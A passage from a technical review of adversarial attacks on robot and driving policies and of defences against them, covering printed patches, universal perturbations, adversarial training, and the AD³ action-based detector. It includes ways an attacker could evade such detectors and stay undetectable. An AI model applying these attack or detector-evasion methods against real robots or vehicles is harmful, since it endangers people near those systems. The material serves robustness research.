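All five groups also tried their patterns on real robots. Wang and colleagues reported the clearest figures. They mounted a printed patch, 18 centimetres wide, facing the camera above a robot arm running OpenVLA. The arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 attempts in each condition. An attacker could hardly compute and print a patch during an episode, so this test presumably relied on frames recorded earlier.

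Yang and colleagues attached their texture to a 3D-printed sphere and ran five tasks on a two-arm robot. The average success rate fell from 60% to 28% for π0 and from 43% to 18% for RDT. These drops are about four-fifths as large as those in simulation on the same tasks.

The other three are closer to demonstrations. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, the robot failed every attempt under attack, but the paper covered only three tasks with a few attempts each. The columns labeled "physical" in that paper come from separate simulator runs with a patch computed from real-world data. Han and colleagues report repeatable control of a Franka arm with a printed patch, and Liu and colleagues report that printed copies of their patches disrupted a real robot.

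These tests are good evidence that a static object can make a real robot fail, but weaker evidence that the adversarial pattern causes the failure. Wang and colleagues compared their patch only with an empty workspace, and Yang and colleagues didn't report a test with a plain sphere. Any unfamiliar object near the robot's work might cause some of the same failures.

### What a visible patch says about faint perturbations

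Several of the simulations include a control. Liu and colleagues put a patch with random colours in the same place as the optimised one. The last column below shows what share of the total loss of success the random patch accounts for.

| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch | Share due to a random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.3% | 32.5% | 53% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 36.8% | 11% |
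| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 38.8% | 21% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 50.0% | 19% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 26.0% | 25% |

For most of these policies, the optimised pattern causes most of the harm. But for FastWAM, a random patch under the object did more harm than the optimised patch anywhere else on the table. Chen and colleagues found an even more extreme case, in which a random patch lowered the transformer policy's success rate on Toolhang from 86% to 12%, and an optimised patch lowered it to 2%. The unaltered picture that Han and colleagues used to start their output-only attack raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 23.5% to 39.5%. That was about a quarter of the attack's total effect, and more than half on the Long tasks.

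A patch can make a policy fail by looking like a strange object or by covering part of the scene, which a faint perturbation of the whole image can't do. So a patch result without a control for these effects is weak evidence about faint perturbations, even if the policy fails every time.

The two kinds of attack also differ in size. One of Chen and colleagues' patches covers 17 × 17 pixels of an 84 × 84 colour image. Changing each of the patch's 867 values by 0.5 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 15, while changing every value in the image by 0.03 gives a norm of about 4. Such a patch is more than three times as large a perturbation by this measure, even though it covers a small area.

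Chen and colleagues tested a fixed perturbation of the whole image and a patch on the same eight policies. The whole-image perturbation did more damage on seven of them, often far more. On Toolhang, for example, it reduced the CNN policy's success rate to 0%, while the patch left it at 48%. The exception was the CNN policy for Lift, whose success rate was 100% under both attacks.

The two attacks also rank the eight policies in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of about 0.85. Patch results may therefore indicate which policies and tasks are fragile, though much of the agreement probably reflects task difficulty. Patch results can't show how small a perturbation of the whole image would be enough for an attack to succeed.

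### Action error and task failure

Measuring a policy's errors on recorded observations takes much less effort than letting it act. This open-loop test compares the policy's action on each perturbed image with the demonstrated action. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions determine what it sees next, and the test measures whether it completes the task.

Larger action errors don't reliably mean more failures. On the transformer policy for Lift, Chen and colleagues tried an attack that directly maximised the distance between the policy's actions and good ones, computing a new perturbation at each decision. Success stayed at 100%. When the same type of attack instead pushed every action towards one fixed target, success fell to 52%. Errors in changing directions may cancel out over time, while errors in one direction accumulate. Alternatively, the first attack may have failed to produce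 large errors, and reporting the size of the errors would settle this.

Yang and colleagues' results show a similar gap, although they measure how far the arm strays from its normal path in closed loop. Their search rewards several things, including task failure. When they removed that reward, RDT's path deviation on a tidy table hardly changed, from 0.19 to 0.18 of the normal start-to-end distance, but the drop in success shrank from 32 points to 19. Two attacks can therefore push the arm almost equally far off course but cause very different failure rates, perhaps because only one of them pushes it off course at the moment of gripping.

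Open-loop error is still useful to an attacker. Kalra and colleagues optimised only this error, and their perturbations stopped almost every policy on Can and Square. The measure is less useful to a defender, because a policy with a low average error can still make a few errors at critical moments, as in the cliff-edge example.

### Driving policies

An end-to-end driving policy turns camera images directly into steering and speed. Kalra and colleagues cite three earlier attacks on behaviour-cloned driving policies, two of them in driving simulations. They describe all three as white-box attacks that compute perturbations while the car is moving. These attacks show that the policies are vulnerable, but they don't show that one fixed pattern would be enough to attack them.

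A variant of the earlier lane example shows why open-loop error is a particularly poor guide here. The car is again x metres from the centre of its lane and the policy corrects a share k of that distance at each step, but the perturbation now adds an error b directly to the correction:

x′ = x − k·x + b

If b is constant, the car settles at x = b/k. If b keeps the same size but changes sign at every step, the car swings only b/(2 − k) to either side.

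| Correction k | Steering error b | Lasting offset, constant error | Lasting offset, alternating error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 m | 0.04 m | 0.013 m |
| 0.05 | 0.02 m | 0.40 m | 0.010 m |

The average size of the steering error is 0.02 metres in all four cases, so an open-loop test would score them the same, but the offsets range from 1 to 40 centimetres. A fixed perturbation that biases the steering in one direction is close to the worst case for a policy that corrects slowly.

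Vision-language driving models are built much like VLAs, with a vehicle's path or controls as the output, so similar weaknesses are plausible. But attack success rates from tabletop robots don't translate directly to cars. A patch on a table can stay in view throughout a task, while a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour passes a poster about three seconds after first seeing it from 40 metres away.

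Three seconds could still be enough to push the vehicle off centre. At ten decisions per second, a vehicle driven by the slowly correcting policy in the table would be 0.31 metres off centre when it reached the poster, and would then drift back. A sticker on the camera lens would keep it 0.40 metres off centre for the whole journey, if the sticker biased the steering the same way in every scene.

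## Whether universal adversarial training carries over to policies

Universal adversarial training relies on conditions that image classification meets almost automatically but a policy may not. In image classification, for example, the training images don't change, and the loss measures roughly what the defender cares about. The argument that the method carries over to policies depends on five premises. How well they hold differs between behaviour cloning, which learns from fixed demonstrations, and reinforcement learning, which collects its own data.

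| Premise | Cloning from fixed demonstrations | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| A batch of observations is enough to update the perturbation | Holds | Holds for changing actions, but lowering the return takes new episodes |
| The perturbation keeps pace with the policy | Probably holds | Doubtful |
| The training data stay representative | Holds during training, fails once the robot drifts off course | Fails, because the policy and the perturbation both change the data |
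| A surrogate loss tracks lost return | Holds only roughly | Often fails, but the agent can measure the return itself |
| The real threat is constant in time | Depends on the attacker | Depends on the attacker |

### Batches of observations

In behavior cloning, each observation comes with a demonstrated action, much as each image comes with a label. Shafahi and colleagues' alternating algorithm therefore needs only a different loss, the policy's error on the demonstrated actions. Kalra and colleagues have already used demonstrations to compute fixed perturbations that attack robot-arm policies. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) describes a similar attack on policies for remote surgery.

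For a reinforcement-learning agent, the preferred action serves as the label. Successive frames are nearly identical, so a δ computed from 128 frames in a row would fit one moment of one game. Drawing each batch at random from a large store of past play avoids this.

Changing an agent's actions is only a proxy for lowering its return. Ying and colleagues use the gradient of the return itself, but estimating it takes new episodes. An update that takes one backward pass for a classifier can therefore require several episodes for an agent.

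The designer also has to decide which observations the agent learns from. In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), the agent acts on perturbed observations during training, but the program computes the learning targets from the true states, which a simulator can provide. This setup would also suit universal training, since a program that stores clean frames can add the latest δ to old ones.

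### Keeping pace with a changing policy

For classifiers, the evidence on this premise was mixed. Cloning should be no worse, because only the network changes.

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes the problem for alternating training in reinforcement learning, where an agent and a learned attacker take turns improving. The attacker learns from episodes that a frozen agent played, but the agent's policy keeps changing during training, so the attacker is always somewhat out of date.

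A single constant pattern is probably easier to keep up to date than that attacker, which is a whole policy. Tekgul and Marchal computed the simplest universal attack on Atari agents, OSFW(U), in five to seven seconds for Pong. Recomputing it 100 times over a training run would add about 12 minutes at most. However, OSFW(U) is designed to change actions, and a perturbation that lowers the return as far as possible would take much longer to update.

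### Data that the policy and the perturbation both change

Behavior cloning can still fail under attack after universal adversarial training, even though its demonstrations stay the same throughout training. The demonstrations contain only states that people reached without an attack. If the adversarially trained policy still makes mistakes, the robot drifts into situations that no demonstration covers.

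In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) draw on theory to explain why action errors are serious. The errors of a policy trained on fixed data can grow with the square of the task's length, while those of an agent that learns by interacting grow only in proportion to it. In their tests of the robot model π0, noise of 2.5% of the largest allowed action lowered the success rate to 52.4%, and noise of 5% made the model fail completely. Universal training would have to push the remaining action error well below these levels, and a steady bias could do more harm than noise of the same size.

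Reinforcement learning has an advantage here because an agent that trains with δ in place visits the states that an attacked agent reaches and can learn to recover from them. But those states depend on both the policy and δ, so after either changes, old episodes no longer show how the current perturbation affects the current agent.

A strong perturbation can also prevent an agent from learning at all. Suppose the agent must make 20 correct decisions in a row to reach a reward. If it gets each one right 95% of the time, it succeeds in about one episode in three. If the perturbation lowers that to 70%, it succeeds in about one episode in 1,250 and has almost no rewards to learn from.

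Several papers avoid exposing an untrained agent to full-strength attacks. Liang and colleagues raise the perturbation budget gradually from zero over the first half of training. The Q-learning paper and *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both start from an agent that has already trained without an attacker, and the 2026 paper also adapts the attack during fine-tuning. The 2026 paper compares its agents with others trained against attacks of constant magnitude, but the direction of those attacks depends on the current observation, so they are not constant perturbations.

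### Training losses and lost return

In behaviour cloning, the defender usually has only the training loss to work with. Guo and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between π0's training loss and its success rate in a pilot study. This is encouraging, but an attacker searches for perturbations with a high loss, and the correlation may not hold for those. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a policy still had a 100% success rate on an easy task under an attack that maximised its action error.

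An ablation in *CIVA* shows that the shift in an agent's action probabilities can be a poor surrogate for how much an attack lowers its score. Wang and colleagues measured this shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Their full attack produced a shift of 1.13 and lowered the score on a walking task by 26%. When they attacked the agent's prediction of its next reward instead of its estimate of future return, the shift was almost as large, at 1.05, but the score fell by only 5%.

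A poor surrogate matters less if the defender can drive the loss to zero, because the return can't fall when the policy chooses the same action with and without δ in every state. The surrogate becomes a problem when the loss is low only on average and the few remaining errors are critical, as in the cliff-edge example.

Reinforcement learning can avoid this by training δ directly on the return, but behavioral cloning can do so only if the designer has a simulator or is willing to let a robot fail repeatedly.

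### How constant the threat is

A sticker on the lens or a stuck pixel affects every frame in the same way. Other threats are less clearly constant. Schott and colleagues cite sensor noise and camera occlusions as reasons to train driving policies against perturbations. Dirt on a lens stays in place, but sensor noise changes with every frame. A patch on a table is fixed in the world but moves in the image when the camera moves.

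An attacker inside the robot's software can change the perturbation at every step, and so can tailor it to each input. Universal training protected classifiers much less against such per-input attacks than against universal ones. The gap could be even wider for a policy whose control loop overshoots.

### A patch updated while the encoder trains

Direct tests of universal adversarial training on policies are few. The closest is by Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*. They fine-tuned the vision encoder of OpenVLA while updating one shared patch, using only recorded robot data. For each batch of 16 images, the procedure works as follows:

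1. Paste the current patch into every image. It covers 50 × 50 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, or about 5%.
2. Change each patch pixel by 2 on the 0 to 255 scale, in the direction that moves the encoder's output further from its output on the clean image and disturbs its match with the written instruction.
3. Update the encoder to minimise the loss below.

½ · ‖E(v) − E₀(v)‖² + ½ · ‖E(v with patch) − E₀(v)‖²

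E is the encoder being trained, E₀ is the original encoder and v is a clean image. The first term preserves the encoder's normal output, and the second trains it to produce the same output when the patch is present. The language model that receives this output stays unchanged.

This is very similar to Shafahi and colleagues' algorithm, with a patch instead of a faint perturbation. But Xu and colleagues replace the patch with random pixels every 1,000 batches so that the encoder doesn't overfit to one pattern. A pixel needs at most 128 steps to cross its range, so each new patch has time to become harmful. The loss is also a less direct proxy for the return than usual, because it compares internal features instead of actions.

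The tests covered the four LIBERO task groups, with 500 attempts per group and three random seeds. Each cell gives the failure rate before and after fine-tuning. The last column is for UADA, an earlier attack that uses the whole model's gradients to push the robot's actions away from the correct ones.

| Task group | No patch | Random patch | Patch of the kind used in training | UADA patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
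| Spatial | 14% → 18% | 35% → 19% | 100% → 39% | 99% → 65% |
| Object | 12% → 17% | 39% → 16% | 100% → 59% | 93% → 59% |
| Goal | 27% → 23% | 38% → 23% | 100% → 74% | 99% → 92% |
| Long | 48% → 49% | 75% → 50% | 100% → 91% | 100% → 97% |

The fine-tuning helps, and it raises the average failure rate without a patch by only about 1.5 points. It removes nearly all the harm from a random patch, which suggests that the encoder has learned to ignore an unfamiliar square in the image. But it removes only about half of the extra failures caused by the optimised patch, and under the UADA patch the robot still fails almost every Goal and Long task.

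Even these gains could be overstated if the test patches were computed on the original encoder. When Sun and colleagues recomputed their attacks on repaired classifiers, success rates rose about ninefold. Fine-tuning a second encoder on random patches alone would also help show how much of the benefit depends on updating the patch adversarially.

Xu and colleagues mention a weakness of using recorded images. The program has no data on where the objects are, so it sometimes pastes the patch over something the robot needs to see. The loss then trains the encoder to describe an object that is no longer visible, which could damage the encoder.

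*When Robots Obey the Patch* calls adversarial training of large robot models "practically prohibitive" because of the interactive data and computation it needs. That may be true of training a whole model by interaction, but Xu and colleagues' method avoids most of these demands by training only the encoder, on fixed data.

Other robustness training for these models is further from the universal method. *STRONG-VLA* (2026) says that existing work mostly fine-tunes on predefined sets of perturbations, which has the same main weakness as the stored pool of 2016. Guo and colleagues' method trains π0 to withstand the worst small errors in its actions and to act consistently when its inputs change. It also learns which type of disturbance currently does the most harm and trains on that one. The method raised average success over 17 disturbances by 12.6 points for π0 and 10.4 for OpenVLA. The visual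 disturbances include dead pixels, blur and changes in lighting, but no optimised universal pattern.

### Reinforcement learning against slowly changing attacks

None of the reinforcement-learning studies discussed here trains an agent against one perturbation that never changes. Liang and colleagues come nearest, with attackers whose perturbation can change only a little from one step to the next. Their method, GRAD, keeps a growing collection of agents and attackers, much as Pérolat and colleagues' fictitious play keeps old perturbations. Each round has four steps:

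1. Play the agents against the attackers and record the returns.
2. Find an equilibrium, which is a mixture of agents and a mixture of attackers such that neither side gains by choosing a different mixture.
3. Train a new agent against attackers drawn from their mixture, and a new attacker against agents drawn from theirs.
4. Add both to the collection.

Keeping old attackers prevents the agent from forgetting how to resist them. Liang and colleagues prove that the process reaches an approximate equilibrium when episodes have a fixed length and the agent chooses from a finite list of actions. The proof doesn't cover their experiments, which use simulated robots with continuous joint commands.

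They tested five such robots, trained ten agents per setting and reported the one with median robustness. They also trained new attackers against each finished agent, which is much more convincing than reusing old attacks. Under slowly changing attacks, GRAD's average return was 45% higher than the strongest alternative's. Part of this gap may come from longer training, since GRAD agents trained for 10 or 20 million steps and the agents from alternating training for 2 or 10 million.

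Agents trained with WocaR, an earlier robust training method, stayed fairly stable under attacks that could change freely but tended to fall to one side under attacks that changed slowly. An agent that resisted every perturbation within the budget would also resist the slowly changing ones, so WocaR's training must have missed some harmful perturbations.

A constant perturbation meets any limit on the rate of change, so GRAD's training should cover it too. But attacks weaken when the limit is close to zero, so this training may require more robustness from the agent than a lens sticker would. The agents in the GRAD paper receive body measurements instead of images, and the paper leaves agents that see pixels to future work.

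### Two defences on Pong

Tekgul and Marchal measured how well existing defences protect Atari agents from fixed perturbations, but they left out adversarial training. Their stated reasons are that earlier work found it unstable for agents and that training on a stored pool of perturbations gave a poor result in 2016. Later methods have much improved on that result.

One defence they tested is state-adversarial regularisation, from Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper. It adds a penalty to the training loss when some perturbation within the budget could change the agent's action in a state. This is a per-input defence because it protects each state separately.

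The other is frame prediction, which a 2017 paper introduced as "visual foresight". A second network predicts the current frame from the last three frames and the agent's actions. If the Q-values for the predicted and observed frames differ too much, the agent treats the observed frame as attacked and acts on the predicted one.

The table gives the average score of DQN agents over ten games of Pong, where scores range from −21 (worst) to 21 (best). Without a defence, every attack lowers the score to about −20 or −21.

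| Attack | Frame prediction, ε = 0.01 | Frame prediction, ε = 0.02 | Regularisation, ε = 0.01 | Regularisation, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| FGSM, new at each step | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −14.6 |
| UAP-S (separate pattern for each stack position) | 0.7 | 9.4 | 21.0 | −20.6 |
| UAP-O (same pattern in every frame) | 0.4 | 5.3 | 21.0 | −20.6 |
| OSFW(U) | −21.0 | −20.5 | 21.0 | −21.0 |

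Regularisation goes from perfect protection to almost none when the attack budget doubles to 0.02. Much of this is explained by the training budget, because Tekgul and Marchal downloaded agents trained with an ε of 1/255, or about 0.004, which is a fifth of 0.02. FGSM nearly ruins the same agents too, so the collapse isn't specific to universal perturbations. On Freeway, the regularised agents' scores fell more gradually, from 30 points without an attack to about 29 at 0.02 and 21 at 0.05.

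Tekgul and Marchal report that training with a larger budget, the obvious remedy, led to poor performance. Universal adversarial training might do better because it requires the agent to resist only one shared pattern, rather than every perturbation in every state. On CIFAR-10, this weaker requirement lowered clean accuracy by about six points less than the stricter one did. An agent might therefore learn to play Pong under a shared perturbation of 0.02 even if it can't learn under the stricter requirement. Training such an agent and then attacking it with a new perturbation would be informative and take little compute.

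Frame prediction fails differently, recovering the full score under FGSM but never under a fixed perturbation. Under UAP-S at ε = 0.01, the agent's score is only about zero, although Tekgul and Marchal call the defense effective against this attack. Under UAP-O, the score falls to −14.1 at ε = 0.05.

A likely reason is that the predictor relies on earlier frames. FGSM's pattern changes from frame to frame, so a predictor that has learned how Pong screens develop will tend to leave it out of its prediction. A fixed pattern also appears in the earlier frames and looks like part of the background, so the predictor may copy it. The scores are higher at 0.02 than at 0.01 for both UAP attacks, perhaps because a stronger perturbation crosses the detection threshold more often.

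### Detecting an attack from the actions

Tekgul and Marchal's own defence ignores the images and watches what the agent does. An agent's actions have a rhythm. After moving up in Pong, for example, it is more likely to do some things than others. An attack tends to disturb this pattern. Their detector, AD³, works as follows:

1. Record 12 episodes of safe play and estimate the probability of each action given the one before it.
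2. Record 24 more safe episodes and set a threshold that the KL divergence from these probabilities seldom or never exceeds.
3. During use, estimate the same probabilities for the current episode. Skip the first 400 steps, because the early estimates are unreliable.
4. Raise an alarm if the divergence stays above the threshold for most of a 200-step window.

These are the settings for Pong, where AD³ detected all five attacks on all three agents without a false alarm. On Freeway, it was perfect in 12 of 15 combinations of agent and attack, and at worst it missed half of the OSFW attacks on the PPO agent. It did worse on Breakout, because an attacked agent often loses before the detector has seen enough actions. Tekgul and Marchal chose the settings that gave the best detection scores for each game and agent, so a defender who doesn't know the attacks in advance might get worse results.

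AD³ detects attacks but doesn't restore the agent's play. In one test on Pong, the agent suspended the game when the alarm sounded, which lowered the share of lost games from 100% to zero at both 0.01 and 0.02, although suspended games don't count as wins. At Pong's 15 decisions per second, the detector also doesn't cover roughly the first 27 seconds, a delay that would be far too long for a car.

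Tekgul and Marchal point out that an attacker who knows about AD³ could apply the perturbation less often, though this weakens the attack. The attacker could also evade AD³ by perturbing only a few steps to steer the agent into a chosen state. Someone who has put a sticker on a lens can't do either, so AD³ suits constant perturbations better than most. But the attacker could still search for a fixed pattern that lowers the return while keeping the sequence of actions normal, by adding the detector's divergence to the search as a penalty.

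### Can memory cancel a constant offset?

A constant perturbation is present in every observation, so a policy with memory might be able to estimate δ during an episode and subtract it. Whether this is possible depends on the task.

Suppose a vehicle at position x moves by its chosen action a, so x′ = x + a, and its sensor reads y = x + δ. The next reading is:

y′ = x′ + δ = x + a + δ = y + a

The readings follow the same rule as the true positions, and δ does not appear in that rule. A policy therefore cannot recover the offset from the way the readings change, however much memory it has. If the policy steers towards zero, the readings will show the vehicle as centred when it is actually at −δ.

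Only the starting position can reveal the offset. If every episode starts at exactly zero, the first reading is δ. If starting positions vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, an offset of 0.1 is too small to detect from one episode. But the average of 100 first readings has a standard error of 0.05, so the offset starts to become detectable. An attacker who uses the same δ in every episode therefore risks detection by averaging, which changing δ between episodes would avoid.

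*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) gives a general definition of undetectable attacks. An attack is "perfect illusory" if the victim's observations and actions, including the first observation, have exactly the same probability distribution with and without it. In the paper's example, an episode starts in one of two states, with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. An attacker who always reports the wrong state lowers the victim's expected return from 1 to 0, but the first state is then reported twice as often as it should be. To stay hidden, the attacker has to tell the truth half the time in the second state, which leaves the victim with an expected return of 1/6.

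Most of Franzmeyer and colleagues' attackers adapt to what happens, but a constant offset can also meet the definition. For example, a robot might start out facing a random direction, with a compass that always reads five degrees too high. Every initial reading is still equally likely, and the readings change normally as the robot turns, so they contain no evidence of the error.

The offset becomes visible when the environment treats some positions differently from others. If the road slopes gently towards its centre, so that x′ = 0.9x + a, the readings follow:

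y′ = 0.9y + a + 0.1δ

Each step now contains a tenth of the offset δ. With random disturbances of 0.02 per step, 100 steps are enough to estimate δ with a standard error of 0.02. A visible landmark or an observed reward could also reveal δ.

Images usually offer more evidence of a fixed pattern. When the camera moves, the scene shifts across the image while a pattern on the lens stays at the same pixels, so averaging many frames blurs the scene and leaves the pattern. If a pixel's brightness varies with a standard deviation of 0.2, about 1,600 unrelated frames would make a constant change of 0.01 noticeable in that pixel. A policy that combines evidence from many pixels could need far fewer. The pattern is harder to detect when the camera always faces the same table, because it could be part of the table. In Pong, however, an agent could compare the screen with the known background.

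A policy may have evidence of an offset and not use it, because ordinary training never includes an offset and so doesn't teach the policy to detect one. The recurrent agent in *CIVA* hadn't trained with perturbations, and a constant one lowered its score on every task. Liang and colleagues' GRAD agents did train against slow perturbations, and they have a memory of 64 units. But the agents from alternating training had the same network, so memory alone can't explain GRAD's advantage.

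*Embodied Active Defense* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows that combining memory and movement can help defend against adversarial patches. The system keeps an estimate of what it is looking at, moves the camera to get a more informative view, and updates the estimate with each new image. It was trained on a broad range of patches that don't depend on a particular attack. The paper reports that the system reduced the average success of unfamiliar patch attacks by 95%. The tasks were face recognition and object detection, where the system can move solely to see better, but a robot that is carrying something has less freedom to move. The patches were also in the scene, so their appearance changed with the viewpoint, which wouldn't happen with a sticker on the lens.

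How the perturbation varies in training probably matters as much as whether the agent has memory. An agent that always trains with the same δ can learn to correct for it without inferring anything. If δ is constant within each episode but differs between episodes, the agent has to estimate it from what it sees. Comparing agents with and without memory under this second kind of training would show whether memory helps. If it does, the agent with memory should start each episode badly and improve as it sees more frames.
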